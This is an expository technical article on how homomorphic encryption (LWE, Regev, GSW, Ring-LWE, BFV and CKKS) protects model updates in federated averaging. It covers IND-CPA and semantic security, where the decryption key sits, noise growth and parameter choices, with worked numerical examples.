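# Homomorphic encryption of model weights in federated learning: what a server learns with and without the decryption key

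## Federated learning, encrypted updates and the meaning of semantic security

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. These owners, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or people with phones. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the trained copy to a server, which averages the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as typed messages and personal photographs, which are useful for training but risky to collect in one place.

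Each client keeps its records but sends the server its trained copy of the model, which contains traces of those records. One way to protect these copies is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the server can average the copies without reading them. How much privacy this gives depends on who holds the decryption key.

### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights. At the start of round $t$ the server has the current weights $w_t$ and sends them to a random selection of clients. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the model's error:

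$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the batch, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and $\eta$ is the step size. After one or more passes through its data, the client returns its own weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average, which Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, a paper on encrypting updates from small devices, calculate over the participating clients alone:

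$$w_{t+1} = \frac{n_1 w_{t+1}^1 + n_2 w_{t+1}^2 + \dots + n_K w_{t+1}^K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of clients taking part in the round. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and that after local training one particular weight stands at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.29. The server does the same for every weight, sends out the result, and the next round begins.

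Some systems send the change in the weights, or the gradient, instead of the weights. The word "update" covers all of these, because the server knows $w_t$ and, if it can read one of them, can usually work out the others by subtraction. McMahan and colleagues point out that if each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the gradients is equivalent to averaging the resulting models.

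In plain federated learning, the server sees each client's update separately, which client sent it, and the average. A client sees its own data and the averaged model, but no other client's update. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, count the server's ability to tell updates apart before averaging as one of its main openings for an attack.

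Most work on encrypted updates assumes a semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, server, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer private data from whatever it receives. This assumption leaves out some real dangers, such as a server that sends a doctored model to one chosen client. A semi-honest server is still a serious threat, because it only reads and computes, and Enthoven and Al-Ars call such passive attacks generally impossible to detect.

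In 2016, McMahan and colleagues noted that for a simple model built on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a person has typed. Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training data from an update. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) used one form of this attack to recover 94–100% of photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single round of gradients. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that another form was unlikely to succeed against modern image models.

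### Encryption that permits addition

A public-key encryption scheme has two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which turns a message into a ciphertext, a scrambled version that looks like random numbers. The decryption key, also called the secret or private key, turns the ciphertext back into the message. Encryption here uses randomness, so encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts.

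An additively homomorphic scheme has one more operation, Add, which takes two ciphertexts and returns a third. If $c_v$ encrypts the list of numbers $v$, and $c_w$ encrypts $w$, then

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Add}(c_v, c_w)) = v + w$$

where Dec is decryption. Some schemes satisfy this equation exactly, others only up to a small error. Add needs no decryption key, so a server can perform it blind. Repeated addition also gives multiplication by a whole number. In the hospital example, the server could add up the encrypted weights with multipliers 1, 3 and 6, and the clients could divide by 10 after decrypting. That is all that federated averaging requires.

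*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes an encrypted round of federated learning. The clients first generate keys and agree on a starting model. Each then trains locally, encrypts its update with the public key and sends the ciphertext to the server over a private channel. The server combines the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted average, which the clients decrypt and use for the next round. As an optional last step, the clients send the decrypted average back to the server.

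Without that last step, the server still coordinates training but can no longer read, test or use the model.

### What semantic security means

The claim that the server "cannot read" a ciphertext needs a definition, because an encryption scheme could prevent the server from recovering the whole update and still reveal the part that matters. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) had card games over the telephone in mind when they wrote *Probabilistic Encryption*. If a player can work out the suit of an encrypted card, the game is spoiled even though the card's value stays secret.

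Semantic security means that an efficient attacker learns nothing about a message from its ciphertext except its length. Two guessing games make "nothing" precise. Let $f$ be any question about a message $m$ that has a definite answer, such as "is the seventh weight positive?" In the first game, the attacker knows how likely each message is but sees no ciphertext, and guesses $f(m)$. Its best strategy is to name the most likely answer, which is right with some probability $p$. In the second game, the attacker knows the public key, chooses $f$ itself, receives an encryption of $m$ and then guesses $f(m)$. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than $p$ in the second game, whatever the question and however the messages are distributed.

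This says what users want from encryption, but it is awkward to prove directly, because it ranges over every question and every distribution. Cryptographers therefore usually work with a simpler test called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. It runs as follows:

1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker encrypts any messages it likes, as many as its running time allows.
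3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, encrypts $m_b$ and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may encrypt more messages. It then guesses $b$, and wins if the guess is right.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the distance from one half. The advantage of an attacker $\mathcal{A}$ is

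$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}) = \left| \Pr[\mathcal{A} \text{ wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

A scheme is IND-CPA secure if this advantage is negligible for every attacker that runs in time polynomial in the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial as the security parameter grows.

Encryption must be random to pass this test. If each message had only one ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt $m_0$ and $m_1$ itself in step 5 and see which result matched. In federated learning, let $m_0$ be a hospital's real update and $m_1$ a list of zeros of the same length. If the server cannot tell which one was encrypted, it learns no more from the ciphertext of the real update than from an encryption of zeros. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use this substitution of zeros for the real update in the security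 proof of their protocol.

### Why the two definitions agree

Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme passing their version of the indistinguishability test is semantically secure. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan later proved that the two notions are equivalent. In *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, Dodis and Ruhl (1999) prove both directions in about a page, and we follow their argument here.

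A scheme that fails the IND-CPA test also fails semantic security. If it fails the test, some attacker can tell encryptions of $m_0$ and $m_1$ apart. When the sender chooses between just these two messages with equal probability, and $f$ is the question of which one was sent, the best guess without the ciphertext is right half the time. The attacker does better than that with the ciphertext.

The other direction takes an attacker that can answer some question $f$ about a message from its ciphertext with probability at least $p + \delta$, where $p$ is again the best blind guess and $\delta$ is the attacker's edge. Draw two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ independently, and encrypt one of them. Run the attacker on the ciphertext and look at its answer. If the answer fits $m_0$ but not $m_1$, guess that the ciphertext holds $m_0$; if it fits only $m_1$, guess $m_1$; otherwise toss a coin. When the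 ciphertext really holds $m_0$, the attacker's answer matches $f(m_0)$ with probability at least $p + \delta$. It matches $f(m_1)$ with probability at most $p$, because the attacker has seen nothing that depends on $m_1$. The chance of guessing correctly is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{answer} = f(m_0)] - \Pr[\text{answer} = f(m_1)]\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$$

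and the case where the ciphertext holds $m_1$ is the mirror image. An attacker that could tell the sign of a weight 60% of the time, where a blind guess is right 50% of the time, would thus yield a way of winning the IND-CPA game at least 55% of the time. Since this is an average over pairs of messages, some particular pair does at least as well, and the attacker can name that pair in step 3.

The brevity makes the result slightly less general. The procedure has to check the attacker's answer against both messages, so Dodis and Ruhl restrict $f$ to questions whose answers can be checked efficiently, whereas Goldwasser and Micali allowed any question. The restriction seems harmless in practice, since an attacker gains little from a guess it cannot check.

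### What the guarantee leaves out

Semantic security is a strong promise about a narrow situation, and federated learning does not always stay inside it.

Semantic security assumes an attacker with limited computing time. A ciphertext together with the public key normally determines the message, so an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible decryption key until one worked. Goldwasser and Micali describe their definition as a polynomially bounded version of Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy, under which even an attacker with unlimited computing time learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext. The bounded version also relies on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

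The IND-CPA test also assumes that the attacker lacks the decryption key. In federated learning, someone has to decrypt the average, and the server may have contact with that party. If a client gives its key to the server, the test's guarantee no longer covers any update encrypted under that key.

Finally, the attacker may encrypt as much as it likes but never sees a decryption. The test therefore does not cover a server that receives the decrypted average from the clients. That case needs a stronger test, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts.

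### Where the decryption key can sit

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one decryption key, which the server does not have. In the system of Correia and colleagues, a trusted outside authority generates the keys and distributes them. They assume that all clients are honest and that none colludes with the server. One leaked copy of the key is enough to decrypt every client's updates, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) treats the common key pair as a critical weakness of such designs.

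Splitting the key removes that single point of failure. Each client generates its own share, and the clients jointly produce one public key. In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), decryption needs every share, so no client can decrypt another's update alone. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove their own multi-key protocol secure even when the server colludes with all clients but one. However, when every share is needed, a single absent client can block decryption for the rest.

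A second server or another outside party that does no averaging can also hold the key. This spares clients the work of managing it, but the protection fails if that party and the averaging server combine the key with the encrypted updates. Clients can hold the key themselves, so a trusted third party is optional, though the survey *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) presents one as a necessity.

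The last place is the averaging server itself. Encryption then protects updates from eavesdroppers on the network, and the server can open each one.

Which of these is practical depends on the clients. In the cross-silo setting, they are institutions with reliable machines that are always online. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts their number at two to hundreds, compared with millions in the cross-device setting, where the clients are phones and other small devices that connect intermittently. Hospitals can sign agreements with one another and take part in a joint decryption. Phones drop out when the battery runs low, so a key that needs every share suits them poorly, and a secret key shared by a million phones is unlikely to stay secret. Correia and colleagues nevertheless aim their shared-key system at small devices, and they tested it with 12 clients.

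With only two clients, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and obtain the other's update, no matter who holds the decryption key.

Researchers hold three differing views on what this means for the server. The first is that the clients should hold the key, so that the server averages updates it cannot read and the clients retain the accuracy of ordinary training. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, argue that privacy always reduces the model's performance, and that a server without the key bears the full loss. Advocates of secure aggregation would let the server read the sum of the updates, which it needs for a usable model, but no individual update.

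## How encryption based on learning with errors hides and adds model weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers it cannot read. Most modern schemes are based on a mathematical problem called learning with errors (LWE), which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A client hides each weight by adding a number that looks random to anyone without the decryption key. When the server adds two hidden weights, it also adds the numbers hiding them. Whoever holds the key can calculate the total of those hiding numbers and subtract it.

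### Linear equations with small errors

Linear equations are easy to solve, even with thousands of unknowns. They become hard when each one is slightly wrong and the arithmetic is modular, meaning that only the remainder after division by a fixed number $q$ counts. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with $q = 17$ and four unknowns, which begins

$$14s_1 + 15s_2 + 5s_3 + 2s_4 \approx 8 \pmod{17}$$

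The solution is $s = (0, 13, 9, 11)$. With these values the left side comes to 262, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the equation is off by one.

In general, the secret $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and $q-1$. (In this setting $n$ is the dimension of the problem and has nothing to do with the number of training examples.) Someone who knows $s$ draws a matrix $A$ of random numbers and a list $e$ of small random errors, usually from a bell curve around zero, and computes

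$$b = As + e \bmod q$$

Each row of $A$ and the matching entry of $b$ form one noisy equation. The search form of LWE is the problem of finding $s$, given $A$ and $b$. The decision form requires only determining whether $b$ came from this formula or consists of uniformly random numbers.

Without the errors, about $n$ equations would be enough to find $s$ by Gaussian elimination, the school method of multiplying equations by suitable numbers and subtracting them until one unknown is left. Take $q = 97$ and the secret $s = (3, 5)$. The exact equations

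$$10s_1 + 20s_2 = 33, \qquad 7s_1 + 50s_2 = 77$$

lead straight to (3, 5). Now add an error of 1 to the first and −2 to the second, so that the right-hand sides read 34 and 75. Elimination returns (76, 51).

The errors ruin the answer because elimination multiplies them along with the equations. To isolate $s_1$, elimination multiplies the first equation by 50 and the second by 20, subtracts, and multiplies the result by 45 to divide by the remaining coefficient modulo 97. The errors grow to 45 × (50 + 40) = 4,050, which is 73 modulo 97, so the answer moves from 3 to 76. With ordinary numbers, one could average the errors out over many equations, but in modular arithmetic a large error wraps around and looks like any other number.

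An attacker with a few more equations could break this toy example by trying all 97² = 9,409 possible secrets. Real systems use an $n$ of about a thousand or more, which makes this search infeasible, and even the best algorithm in Regev's survey takes time exponential in $n$. In federated learning, a server may gather millions of ciphertexts under one key. The extra equations hardly help it find the secret, because anyone can combine a modest number of equations into as many new ones as they like, with only slightly larger errors.

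Theoretical evidence also suggests that LWE is hard. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by whole-number combinations of a few fixed vectors, and estimating the length of its shortest nonzero vector is a long-studied problem with no known efficient solution. Regev, in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of such problems on every lattice, including the hardest.

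Encryption needs the decision form to be hard, and for a prime $q$ of moderate size this follows from the hardness of the search form. An attacker who can solve the decision form can use that ability to find $s$ one entry at a time. To test a guess $g$ for the first entry, the attacker draws a random number $r$ for each noisy equation $(a, b)$, adds $r$ to the first entry of $a$ and adds $rg$ to $b$. If the guess is right, the result is another valid noisy equation for $s$. If it is wrong, the right-hand side is off by $r(g - s_1)$, which is uniformly random, so the result is a uniformly random pair. The decision algorithm can tell these cases apart, so the attacker finds each entry in at most $q$ guesses.

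An attacker can similarly pick a random $t$ and change the secret from $s$ to $s + t$. A method that worked on even a modest fraction of secrets would therefore work on all of them, so users don't need to worry about drawing a weak key.

### Adding two encrypted weights by hand

The simplest LWE encryption uses $s$ itself as the key for both encrypting and decrypting. To encrypt a whole-number weight $m$, a client draws a fresh random list $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends $a$ together with

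$$c = \langle a, s \rangle + e + \Delta m \bmod q$$

where $\langle a, s \rangle = a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_n s_n$, and the scale $\Delta$ lifts the weight above the error. Here are two clients with $q = 97$, $s = (3, 5)$ and $\Delta = 10$:

| | $a$ | $\langle a, s \rangle$ mod 97 | Error | Weight | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (10, 20) | 33 | 1 | 2 | 33 + 1 + 20 = 54 |
| Client 2 | (7, 50) | 77 | −2 | 3 | 77 − 2 + 30 = 105, or 8 |
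| Sum | (17, 70) | 13 | −1 | 5 | 62 |

The server receives (10, 20) with 54 and (7, 50) with 8. It adds them entry by entry and gets (17, 70) with 62. To decrypt, a client computes 17 × 3 + 70 × 5 = 401, which is 13 modulo 97, and subtracts 13 from 62 to get 49. Dividing by the scale gives 4.9, which rounds to 5, the sum of the two weights. The client gets 49 instead of 50 because the errors add up to −1.

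If decision LWE is hard, $\langle a, s \rangle + e$ looks uniformly random to anyone without $s$. Adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one, modulo 97, gives another uniformly random number. An encryption of 2 therefore looks the same as an encryption of 3, as the IND-CPA test requires.

Anyone who has $s$ can decrypt the individual ciphertexts as easily as the sum. For client 1, 54 − 33 = 21, and dividing by 10 and rounding gives 2. For client 2, 8 − 77 = −69, which is 28 modulo 97, and the same step gives 3. Because a sum of ciphertexts has the same form as a single ciphertext, no key in this scheme can decrypt only sums.

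In the toy example, the total weight must stay below 10, or it wraps around. The errors must add up to less than 5 in size, or the result rounds to the wrong number. If each client's error can be as large as 2, the errors from two clients add up to at most 4, but those from three could reach 6. Each ciphertext also needs its own $a$. If a client used the same $a$ for two weights, the server could subtract one ciphertext from the other, cancel $\langle a, s \rangle$ and recover the difference between the weights.

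### Regev's public-key scheme and its proof

In this example, everyone who can encrypt can also decrypt. A public key lets clients encrypt without being able to decrypt, which is useful when they split the decryption key $s$ and none of them knows all of it.

In Regev's scheme, the public key is a list of $M$ noisy equations, written as the pair $(A, b)$, and the decryption key is $s$. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds a random subset of the equations to get a new noisy equation $(a', b')$. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds $q/2$, rounded down, to $b'$. The holder of $s$ computes $b' - \langle a', s \rangle$ and decrypts the bit as 0 if the result is near zero and 1 if it is near $q/2$.

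Regev suggests a prime $q$ between $n^2$ and $2n^2$, $M = 1.1\, n \log q$ equations, and errors with a standard deviation of $q / (\sqrt{n} \log^2 n)$. Decryption fails only if the errors in the chosen subset add up to more than $q/4$. With these settings, their sum has a standard deviation below $q / \log n$, so the chance of failure is negligible.

The proof shows that an attacker who correctly guesses the encrypted bit noticeably more than half the time could be used to solve decision LWE.

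The first step replaces the noisy equations in the public key with a list of uniformly random numbers. The attacker receives this list and guesses random bits encrypted with it, and the correct guesses are counted. If the attacker does noticeably worse than with a real public key, the count distinguishes noisy equations from random numbers, which solves decision LWE. So if decision LWE is hard, the attacker must do about as well with a random public key as with a real one. A random public key has no matching decryption key, but the attacker cannot detect this.

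The second step shows that, under a random public key, the ciphertext is almost uniformly random whichever bit it holds. A sender can choose among $2^M = q^{1.1n}$ subsets, which for large $n$ is far more than the $q^{n+1}$ possible values of the pair $(a', b')$. The leftover hash lemma then implies that the sum of a random subset is extremely close to uniform, even for someone who knows the whole list. Adding $q/2$ to a uniform number leaves it uniform, so the ciphertext reveals essentially nothing about the bit, and even an attacker with unlimited time is right only about half the time. By the first step, an attacker with limited time is also right only about half the time when the public key is real.

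Regev notes that the scheme is inefficient. With $n = 1{,}024$ and his settings, the public key takes up about 60 megabytes, and each encrypted bit takes up more than 20,000 bits. Bits also add modulo 2, because each 1 is encoded as $q/2$ and two of them sum to $q$, which wraps around to zero. Using a smaller scale than $q/2$, like the 10 in the example above, makes it possible to encrypt and add whole numbers.

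### The approximate eigenvector scheme

Adding ciphertexts is easy in all these schemes, but multiplying them is harder. Gentry, Sahai and Waters, in *Homomorphic Encryption from Learning with Errors*, published in 2013, found a way to do both with ordinary matrix arithmetic. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In their scheme, the ciphertext is a matrix $C$, the decryption key is a vector $v$, and the message $\mu$, a small whole number, is the eigenvalue, up to a small error:

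$$Cv = \mu v + e$$

To decrypt, the holder of $v$ picks a large entry $v_i$, multiplies row $i$ of $C$ by $v$ to get $\mu v_i + e_i$, then divides by $v_i$ and rounds.

If $C_1$ and $C_2$ encrypt $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ under the same key, then

$$(C_1 + C_2)v = (\mu_1 + \mu_2)v + (e_1 + e_2)$$

$$C_1 C_2 v = C_1(\mu_2 v + e_2) = \mu_1\mu_2 v + \mu_2 e_1 + C_1 e_2$$

The sum of the matrices encrypts the sum of the messages, and the product of the matrices encrypts the product of the messages. In the second line, the error stays small only if the entries of $C_1$ are small. Gentry and colleagues ensure this by writing the entries in binary, so that the matrix contains only zeros and ones. They also build the matching powers of two into $v$ so that the product $Cv$ does not change. If the messages are bits, one multiplication enlarges the error by a factor of at most $N + 1$, where $N$ is the number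 of rows.

Security again depends on the hardness of LWE. The sender hides $\mu$ with $N$ random subset sums of the public noisy equations, computed by multiplying the list of equations by a random matrix of zeros and ones. The proof follows the same two steps as Regev's.

The matrices are far too large for encrypting model weights. They have $N = (n+1)(\lfloor \log_2 q \rfloor + 1)$ rows and as many columns. With $n = 1{,}024$ and a 26-bit $q$, $N$ is 26,650, so the matrix for one small number has about 710 million one-bit entries and takes up 89 megabytes. A model with a million weights, which normally takes up 4 megabytes, would grow to 89 terabytes per client per round. Almost all of this extra size supports multiplication, which federated averaging does not need. Gentry and colleagues wrote that schemes based on plain LWE perform much worse than those based on its structured form, Ring-LWE.

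### Ring-LWE: polynomials instead of vectors

Much of the bulk comes from the random matrix $A$, in which every row is a new list of $n$ numbers. Ring-LWE derives $n$ rows from a single list. For $n = 4$ the rows are

$$(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4),\quad (a_2, a_3, a_4, -a_1),\quad (a_3, a_4, -a_1, -a_2),\quad (a_4, -a_1, -a_2, -a_3)$$

so four numbers do the work of sixteen. For $n = 2{,}048$, the saving is from about 4.2 million numbers to 2,048.

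This pattern is what one gets by treating lists as polynomials. The list becomes the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below $n$. Polynomials multiply in the usual way, except that $x^n$ counts as −1 and all coefficients are taken modulo $q$. A Ring-LWE sample is a pair $(a, b)$ with

$$b = a \cdot s + e$$

where all four letters now stand for polynomials: $a$ is random, $s$ is secret and $e$ has small coefficients. One such pair contains $n$ noisy equations. As with plain LWE, the search form asks for $s$, and the decision form asks whether $b$ is random. The fast Fourier transform also makes the multiplications quick.

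Algebraic structure can make the decision problem easy. For example, if $x^n$ counted as +1, an attacker could set $x = 1$. Each sample would then become an equation about plain numbers, with the sum of the coefficients of $s$ as its only unknown, and the attacker could try all $q$ possible values. This shortcut doesn't work when $x^n = -1$ and $n$ is a power of two. Ring-LWE has its own proof of hardness, but the proof relies on lattices with a matching symmetry, and Regev's survey leaves open whether problems on such lattices are easier than on general ones.

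### BFV: exact sums of whole numbers

The BFV scheme, named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren, is one of the two Ring-LWE schemes that researchers most often use to average updates. *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, by Fan and Vercauteren, adapted an existing scheme of Brakerski's to use polynomials instead of vectors.

1. Key generation. Draw a secret polynomial $s$ with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, a random polynomial $a$ and a small error $e$. The decryption key is $s$, and the public key is the pair $p_0 = -a s + e$ and $p_1 = a$.
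2. Encryption. Write the message as a polynomial $m$ whose coefficients are whole numbers modulo $t$, where $t$ is much smaller than $q$ (and no longer stands for a training round). Draw another polynomial $u$ with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and two small errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. With the scale $\Delta = \lfloor q/t \rfloor$, the ciphertext is

$$c_0 = p_0 u + e_1 + \Delta m, \qquad c_1 = p_1 u + e_2$$

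3. Addition. Add the two $c_0$ parts and the two $c_1$ parts.
4. Decryption. Compute $c_0 + c_1 s$, multiply by $t/q$ and round each coefficient to the nearest whole number.

Decryption works because the large random terms cancel. Substituting the definitions gives

$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + v, \qquad v = e u + e_1 + e_2 s$$

Every term in the noise $v$ is a small polynomial or a product of small polynomials, so rounding removes $v$. The key holder did the same calculation in the two-client example by subtracting 13 and rounding 4.9 to 5.

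The security proof uses Ring-LWE twice. The public key is a Ring-LWE sample with secret $s$, so an attacker cannot tell it from two random polynomials. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ replaced by random polynomials, $p_0 u + e_1$ and $p_1 u + e_2$ are two more Ring-LWE samples, this time with secret $u$, so they look random as well. Adding $\Delta m$ to a polynomial that looks random gives another that looks random, so the attacker cannot detect the addition. This second use of Ring-LWE replaces the leftover hash lemma in Regev's proof.

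A message polynomial has $n$ coefficients, usually between 2,048 and 16,384, and each can hold a different weight. One ciphertext can therefore carry $n$ weights, and the server can add all the weights in two ciphertexts, position by position, with a single addition. A model with more than $n$ weights needs several ciphertexts.

Federated averaging also avoids multiplying two ciphertexts, the most awkward part of BFV. This multiplication increases the noise by a large factor and produces a ciphertext with a third polynomial, which the server can remove only with an extra public key that contains a disguised form of $s^2$. Fan and Vercauteren had to assume that publishing this key is safe, but a system that only adds ciphertexts needs neither the key nor the assumption.

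### How the noise grows with the number of clients

Let $B$ be the largest possible error in a coefficient. Software libraries often set it to six standard deviations, or 19.2 for a standard deviation of 3.2. Each coefficient of $eu$ or $e_2 s$ is a sum of $n$ terms no larger than $B$. With $e_1$ added, the noise in a new ciphertext is at most $(2n + 1)B$. For $n = 2{,}048$ and $B = 19.2$, this is about 79,000. Typical noise is much lower, because positive and negative terms partly cancel.

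When clients share one key, the noise in the sum of $K$ updates is at most

$$K(2n+1)B$$

The noise bound grows in proportion to the number of clients and is about 790,000 for ten clients. Splitting the key adds more noise because, as Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024) point out in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, the full decryption key is then the sum of $K$ separate keys, and the error in the public key is the sum of $K$ errors. The bound becomes $K(2nK + 1)B$, which grows roughly with the square of the number of clients and is about 7.9 million for ten clients.

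That sounds like a lot, but $q$ is far larger. BFV decrypts correctly as long as

$$\text{noise} < \frac{q}{2t} - \frac{t}{2}$$

and each extra bit in $q$ roughly doubles the noise it can tolerate. Going from ten clients to a thousand under a shared key requires about seven more bits for the noise, and as many again for $t$ if the sum itself becomes a hundred times larger.

### CKKS: approximate sums of real numbers

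Model weights are real numbers, and training tolerates small errors in them. The CKKS scheme, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, takes advantage of this. In the version that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use for averaging, key generation, encryption and addition are the same as in BFV. The difference is in the scale and the last step. The client chooses $\Delta$ according to the precision it wants, and decryption divides by $\Delta$ without rounding the noise away:

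$$\frac{c_0 + c_1 s}{\Delta} = m + \frac{v}{\Delta}$$

The noise remains in the result as a small error. With ten clients, a shared key, $n = 2{,}048$ and $\Delta = 2^{40}$, the error in the sum is at most 790,000 divided by $2^{40}$, or about 0.0000007. The error in the average is a tenth of that, which is too small to matter for training. However, the leftover noise depends on the key and can expose the key to someone who sees decrypted results.

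CKKS in its general form packs only $n/2$ numbers into a ciphertext, because it arranges them so that ciphertexts can also be multiplied. If ciphertexts only need to be added, the weights can go directly into the coefficients, and each ciphertext can hold $n$ of them.

The choice between BFV and CKKS for averaging is mostly a matter of convenience. BFV returns the exact sum of the rounded weights, but it needs a separate modulus $t$, which CKKS does not. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that the two schemes need a similar $q$ for the same precision, though CKKS does better when the precision is very high.

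### From a real-valued weight to a ciphertext

Before encrypting weights with BFV, clients turn each one into a whole number by multiplying it by an agreed scaling factor $S$ and rounding. Encryption then applies a separate scaling factor, $\Delta$.

Take the three hospitals from the earlier example, whose values for one weight are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 and whose multipliers are 1, 3 and 6. With $S = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$, the values become 32,768, 26,214 and 13,107. The server, working on ciphertexts, computes

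$$1 \times 32{,}768 + 3 \times 26{,}214 + 6 \times 13{,}107 = 190{,}052$$

The hospitals decrypt this total and divide it by 10 × 65,536, which gives 0.289996. The true average is 0.29. Rounding shifts the average by at most $1/(2S)$, or about 0.000008.

Next, $t$ must be chosen large enough to hold the total. If the hospitals limit every weight to between −1 and 1, the total lies between −655,360 and 655,360. Negative numbers take up half of the available range, so $t$ must be above 1,310,720, and $2^{21}$ is large enough. If $t$ were too small, a large positive total could wrap around and come out negative without any warning.

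The size of $q$ depends on the noise in the total. Multiplying a ciphertext by 6 multiplies its noise by 6, so for $n = 2{,}048$ the noise in the total is at most about 790,000, ten times that of a single ciphertext. Correct decryption then requires a 43-bit $q$. The hospitals could reduce the noise in the total to that of three ciphertexts by multiplying their own weights before encrypting them.

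A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 2,048 coefficients of 43 bits. It holds 2,048 weights in 22 kilobytes, or 86 bits per weight, compared with 32 bits for an unencrypted weight. A million-weight model therefore takes up 10.8 megabytes instead of 4. Encrypting the same model with the approximate eigenvector scheme would make it about eight million times larger than those 10.8 megabytes.

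Clients who hold the decryption key can save about half of that. In secret-key versions of BFV and CKKS, one of the two polynomials in a ciphertext is random and does not depend on the key. In their work on multi-key averaging, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues have the clients generate this polynomial from a short shared seed instead of sending it. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses a compact secret-key scheme from this family for a large and changing population of phones, and the data each phone sends approaches the size of the unencrypted update.

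### Choosing parameters for 128-bit security

The calculation above sets a minimum for $q$, and security sets a maximum that depends on $n$. If $q$ grows while the errors stay the same size, the errors become smaller relative to $q$ and the equations become easier to solve. A larger $n$ makes them harder to solve. In practice, one works out how large $q$ must be for the sums to decrypt correctly, then picks an $n$ large enough to make that $q$ safe.

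Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, published tables for this purpose in December 2024. HomomorphicEncryption.org, the group behind an earlier standard from 2018, describes them on its *Security Guidelines* page as more up to date than its own. The following limits apply to keys with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3.19:

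| Dimension $n$ | Largest $q$, 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 53 bits | 36 bits | 27 bits |
| 4,096 | 106 bits | 73 bits | 56 bits |
| 8,192 | 214 bits | 147 bits | 114 bits |
| 16,384 | 430 bits | 297 bits | 230 bits |

A scheme has 128-bit security if the best attack takes at least as much work as finding the key of a 128-bit cipher by trial, roughly $2^{128}$ operations. The hospitals' 43-bit $q$ meets this level at $n = 2{,}048$ but not the 192-bit level. If they doubled $n$ to 4,096, the noise would double too, and $q$ would need 44 bits, which is within the limit even for 256-bit security. Each ciphertext would be about twice as long but would hold twice as many weights, so for a model that fills its ciphertexts, the bandwidth would rise only from 86 to 88 bits per weight.

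Published systems often use a much larger $q$. For 16 clients with a split key and 45 bits of precision, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues chose $n = 16{,}384$ and a 240-bit $q$. Most of the extra length makes room for smudging noise, which the clients add during decryption to protect the key. A model with 1,638,400 weights fills 100 ciphertexts, at 480 bits per weight, or 15 times the unencrypted size. On a single thread of a laptop processor, encryption took 1.1 seconds per client, the server's additions 0.24 seconds and joint decryption 2.5 seconds. Sending the 98 megabytes of ciphertext at 100 megabits per second would take about 8 seconds, so the network is likely to limit clients like these more than the arithmetic does.

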